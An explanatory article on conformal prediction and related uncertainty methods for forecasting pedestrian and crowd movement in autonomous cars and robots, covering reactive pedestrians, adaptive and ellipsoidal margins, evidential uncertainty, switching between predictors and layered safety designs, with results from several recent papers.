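*Conformal prediction* adds a margin to a forecast based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose software has forecast where each of 19 pedestrians would be in two seconds, and the 18th smallest error was 0.9 metres. If engineers draw a circle of radius 0.9 metres around the next pedestrian's forecast position, the pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of being inside it.

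This works because, if the new pedestrian is like the other 19, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a sorted list of all 20 errors. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 0.9 metres. In general, to cover a share 1 − α of future errors using *N* past ones, engineers choose the error with rank

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method works with any predictor, so it doesn't require a theory of why people move. A goal-based model, a neural network and a straight-line rule can all have valid 90% circles, though a poor predictor will need larger ones.

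The stricter the target, the more data the method needs. To cover 99.9% of errors, engineers need at least 999 past errors, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest of them. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any recorded, so the margin has to be infinite.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone the car meets. If nine in ten pedestrians are adults, circles that contain 95% of the adults and only 45% of the children still contain 90% of pedestrians overall.

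### When people react to the car

The counting argument fails if the new pedestrian is unlike the earlier ones, and a car can cause this by changing how it drives. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a slow, distant car and find that a small margin is enough. If the car then uses that margin to drive closer or faster, pedestrians respond differently, and the errors measured earlier no longer justify the margin.

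The test used a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car as it approached, and a predictor that did not account for this reaction. The margin was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. A margin set from recordings in which the pedestrian did not react contained the path in almost none. Updating the margin after each round of driving, without allowing for the effect of the car's next plan, also failed in the early rounds, but it recovered once the margin stopped changing much.

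Their solution is to change the margin gradually and allow for the most that the pedestrian's behaviour could change as a result. If *r* is the current margin and *q* is the margin that the latest recordings call for, and *q* is smaller, the next margin is

(*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ)

Here κ is the most that the pedestrian's path can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the margin. If *r* is 2 metres, *q* is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 metres. The car has cut its margin by 0.96 metres, which could shift the pedestrian's path by up to 0.24 metres, so the new margin is *q* plus 0.24 metres. In the simulation, this approach kept to the 90% target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres.

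The guarantee assumes that engineers know κ and have a safe margin to start from. The first assumption is hard to defend for road crossings, because pedestrians can react abruptly. If a woman crosses when she has four seconds and waits when she has slightly less, a tiny change in the car's speed can determine whether she steps into the road. A κ large enough to cover such abrupt changes could make the car's margin too wide to be useful.

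Another approach is to simulate people's reactions to the robot's plan and set the margin from the simulated errors. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a system that does this, and one round of simulation captured most of the interaction. However, the people in the test followed the same rules of movement as those in the system's simulator, which real pedestrians might not follow.

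### Margins that adjust on the move

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin while the robot is moving. In the simplest version, the software checks each forecast against where the person went. With a target of 90%, it might add 9 centimetres to the margin whenever the person was outside it (a miss) and subtract 1 centimetre whenever they were inside (a hit). These changes balance out only if there is one miss for every nine hits, so over a long period the share of misses settles near 10%. This can hold even when people react to the robot or conditions change.

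Adaptive safety margins have a weaker guarantee, which covers only their average success rate over time. A robot whose margins work for nine minutes and then fail for one would meet a 90% target, and the failures are likely to come just after conditions change. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a compromise. The software tests whether past data still match current conditions, uses the ordinary margin if they do, and switches to an adaptive one if they don't. After the switch, the guarantee holds only on average over time.

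Adaptive margins have reduced simulated robots' collisions with people but not prevented them all. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to cross a 12-metre square containing 20 people while staying out of the margins around their predicted positions. It collided with someone in 3% of runs. When a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, it collided in 13% of runs, compared with 27% and 30% for two earlier systems. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the loss of performance in unfamiliar crowds but does not eliminate it.

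They also found that the choice of predictor hardly mattered. With the faster people, the robot reached its goal in 87% of runs whether its forecasts came from a neural network or from assuming that everyone would keep their current velocity. How the robot used the margins mattered more. It succeeded in only 77% of runs when it received the margins as information but its training did not penalise entering them.

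A circle wastes space when most errors lie in one direction, such as when people walk faster than expected along a predictable line. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of recent errors. In crowds unlike those in training, the ellipses covered 60% less area than circles on average and still contained more of the true positions, but they fell short of the 90% target. In a stream of people crossing the robot's path, they contained about 80% of positions on average. Partway through the runs, the share for forecasts one step ahead fell to 74% with ellipses and 52% with circles.

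One reason is that the software capped the size of the margins so that the robot could keep moving, which removes the usual guarantee. The robot collided in 2% of runs in familiar crowds and 13% to 24% of runs in unfamiliar ones, where the system by Yao and colleagues collided in 20% to 30%. Some of the robot's collisions may have been unavoidable, because people in the crossing stream moved at about 1.8 metres per second and the robot could move at only 1 metre per second.

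### Predictors that report their own uncertainty

Rather than adding a margin afterwards, engineers can train a predictor to estimate how reliable its own answers are. TrEP, the crossing predictor that did no better than chance when researchers trained it in Toronto and tested it elsewhere, was designed for this. As Zhang, Tian and Ding explain in *TrEP*, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a single probability. With evidence *e*₁ for crossing and *e*₂ for not crossing, the calculation is

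probability of crossing = (*e*₁ + 1) / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2)

The probability is 50% both with no evidence and with 8 units of evidence on each side, but the uncertainty falls from 1, its maximum, to 0.11. In principle, a planner can therefore distinguish a pedestrian for whom the model has no evidence from one who is giving mixed signals.

In practice, the uncertainty value may add little to the probability. Zhang and colleagues show both for six pedestrians, and in every case the uncertainty is what the formulas give when all the evidence supports one outcome. It can then be calculated from the probability alone, so it gives a planner no new information about these six people.

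When Zhang and colleagues excluded cases with uncertainty above 0.6, accuracy rose from 92% to 93% on PIE, from 88% to 91% on JAAD and from 82% to 85% on PSI. On PSI, this removed a quarter of the cases. A car cannot ignore those pedestrians, so it would have to slow down for all of them.

One of the six was a child crossing the street with an adult. The model gave the child an uncertainty of 1, perhaps because it had seen few children in training. This was useful because a car could respond by slowing down. But the model was fairly confident, and wrong according to the dataset's labels, about two people walking in front of the car to board a bus. Such a model is therefore not guaranteed to give high uncertainty when it is wrong.

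Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues train networks to predict uncertainty that matches their actual errors. The training software measures how many standard deviations each true position is from the centre of the predicted bell curve, then compares the spread of these distances with the spread that correct curves would produce. It penalises the network for the difference between the two spreads, and separately for the distance between the centre and the true position.

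For Social-LSTM, this reduced the share of true positions outside the largest region from about 11% to 6%, when it should have been 1%. The robot also became slower. In Zara, one of the four locations, retraining cut its collision rate from 16% to 12%, but the robot took 38% longer to reach its goal.

Retraining did not protect the networks from distribution shift. One retrained network had an average calibration error of about 6 percentage points in familiar locations and 15 in unfamiliar ones. The original network's error in familiar locations was 11 points, so the retrained network was less well calibrated in unfamiliar locations than the original was in familiar ones.

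### Switching between two predictors

Sun and colleagues used a learned predictor, which was more accurate on familiar roads, and a goal-based one, which was more accurate on unfamiliar roads. They also tested several ways to decide when to switch from the learned predictor to the goal-based one.

One method was to train five copies of the learned predictor from different starting points and switch when the copies disagreed. Another was to train a classifier to recognise bad forecasts, using training examples where the predictor made unusually large errors. A third was to watch the first five steps of a driver's movement and switch if they did not match the forecast. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

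| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor only | 2.96 m | 1.69 m | 7.09 m |
| Goal-based predictor only | 0.80 m | 1.06 m | 1.04 m |
| Switch when five copies disagree | 1.27 m | 0.94 m | 2.27 m |
| Switch when a classifier detects a bad forecast | 0.68 m | 0.74 m | 1.06 m |
| Switch after watching five steps | 0.82 m | 0.85 m | 1.52 m |

The five copies often made the same mistake, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. On new exits, switching by disagreement did worse than always using the goal-based predictor. The classifier did better because bad forecasts often had visible faults, such as leaving the road or failing to stop at a stop sign. It had learned to spot these faults from rare failures on familiar roads, and this was just as useful on unfamiliar ones.

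Comparing a forecast with what the driver actually does is the most reliable way to detect a bad forecast, if there is time to wait. When the software compared all 30 steps, it identified every bad forecast, but by then the period the forecast covered had passed. Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of check as a backup to faster methods.

None of these methods is guaranteed to work, and the classifier's success may not carry over to pedestrians. A forecast that a car will drive through a traffic island is obviously wrong, but a forecast that a woman at a bus stop will stay there looks reasonable even if she then steps into the road. Sun and colleagues accept that a classifier could miss plausible mistakes of this kind. Switching to a second predictor also helps only if it is right when the first is wrong.

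### A plan with a stop in reserve

In a layered design, the car uses a prediction of what a person will do to choose an efficient plan. It also uses a motion limit, based on everywhere the person could be, to rule out any plan that would leave it without a safe way to stop or get clear. On the earlier figures, a car can pass someone standing 1.5 metres from its path at up to 22 km/h and still avoid hitting her if she walks out. If the software predicts that she will cross, the car can slow down early and let her go first. Even if it predicts that she will stay, the car can pass at no more than 22 km/h.

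A wrong prediction then causes only delay or discomfort, as long as the sensors have detected the woman and she stays within the assumed limit. The prediction can be a goal estimate or a network's forecast, and it doesn't need to be right 999 times in 1,000. This arrangement also limits how much the prediction can help, because the car still has to pass her at 22 km/h even if the software gives a very high probability that she is waiting for a bus.

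Robots in crowds could not move at all under limits this cautious, so some layered designs base the limit on a forecast of people's movements. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot. The software forecasts each person's path and puts an adaptive conformal margin around it. A planner then looks for an efficient route, with a penalty for cutting into the margins. A separate check accepts the route only if it stays outside every margin. If the route fails, the software tests some simple alternatives, such as slowing down or braking while turning, and the robot brakes if those fail too.

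The planner is allowed to cut into the margins because never crossing them can leave it with no route. This happened to the robot in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. It then followed its previous plan, but its guarantee lapsed if it did so for longer than the forecast covered. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a planner with strict margins never finished in time in one crowd of eight people. Their own robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every type of crowd and collided in at most 10%. Each type had only ten runs, so one extra collision would raise the collision rate by 10 percentage points.

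The separate check increased the robot's average closest distance to people from 52 to 56 centimetres and lengthened its journey from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds.

Guo and colleagues do not assume that braking is always safe. Their guarantee says that, in the long run, the share of moments when the robot is too close to someone is at most

share of errors the margins may miss + share of moments with an undetected person + share of moments with no approved action

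If these shares were 5%, 1% and 4%, the robot could be too close to someone 10% of the time without breaking the guarantee. The formula is useful for tracking the risks, but it provides a much weaker guarantee than a stop that is always available.

The two layers can also fail together, because the margin surrounds the forecast and a badly wrong forecast puts the margin in the wrong place. If the software predicts that a man will walk past a doorway but he turns into it, the robot may plan its route through the spot where he is standing. A limit drawn around his current position using only his top speed and acceleration would not fail in this way.

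### How tight the limit should be

Layered designs settle part of the disagreement between the three views. If a machine can still do its job under a limit based only on how people can physically move, its safety does not depend on guessing their goals. The choice between goal inference and learned predictors then affects how fast and smoothly it works. A factory arm that stops in a third of a second can often work under such a limit, as can a car on a wide road with pedestrians several metres away.

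The disagreement returns when that speed limit is too slow. A car passing a pedestrian 1 metre from its path must slow to 7 km/h if she might walk out at 1.5 metres per second. Passing at 30 km/h is safe only if she steps out at no more than about 0.84 metres per second. She can easily walk faster than that, so the higher speed relies on an assumption about what she will choose to do. Supporters of goal inference would justify that assumption with an estimate of her intention, and supporters of learned predictors would use a network's forecast. Supporters of motion limits would look for a rule that applies to everyone in her situation, such as a red light for pedestrians.

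All three would need strong evidence. Engineers using recordings alone would need about 3,000 comparable encounters in which nobody stepped out to be 95% confident that the chance of her stepping out is below the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,000. Recordings of human drivers could supply that many encounters, but those drivers slow down for people who look likely to cross, so the recordings may be weak evidence of what happens when a car doesn't slow down.
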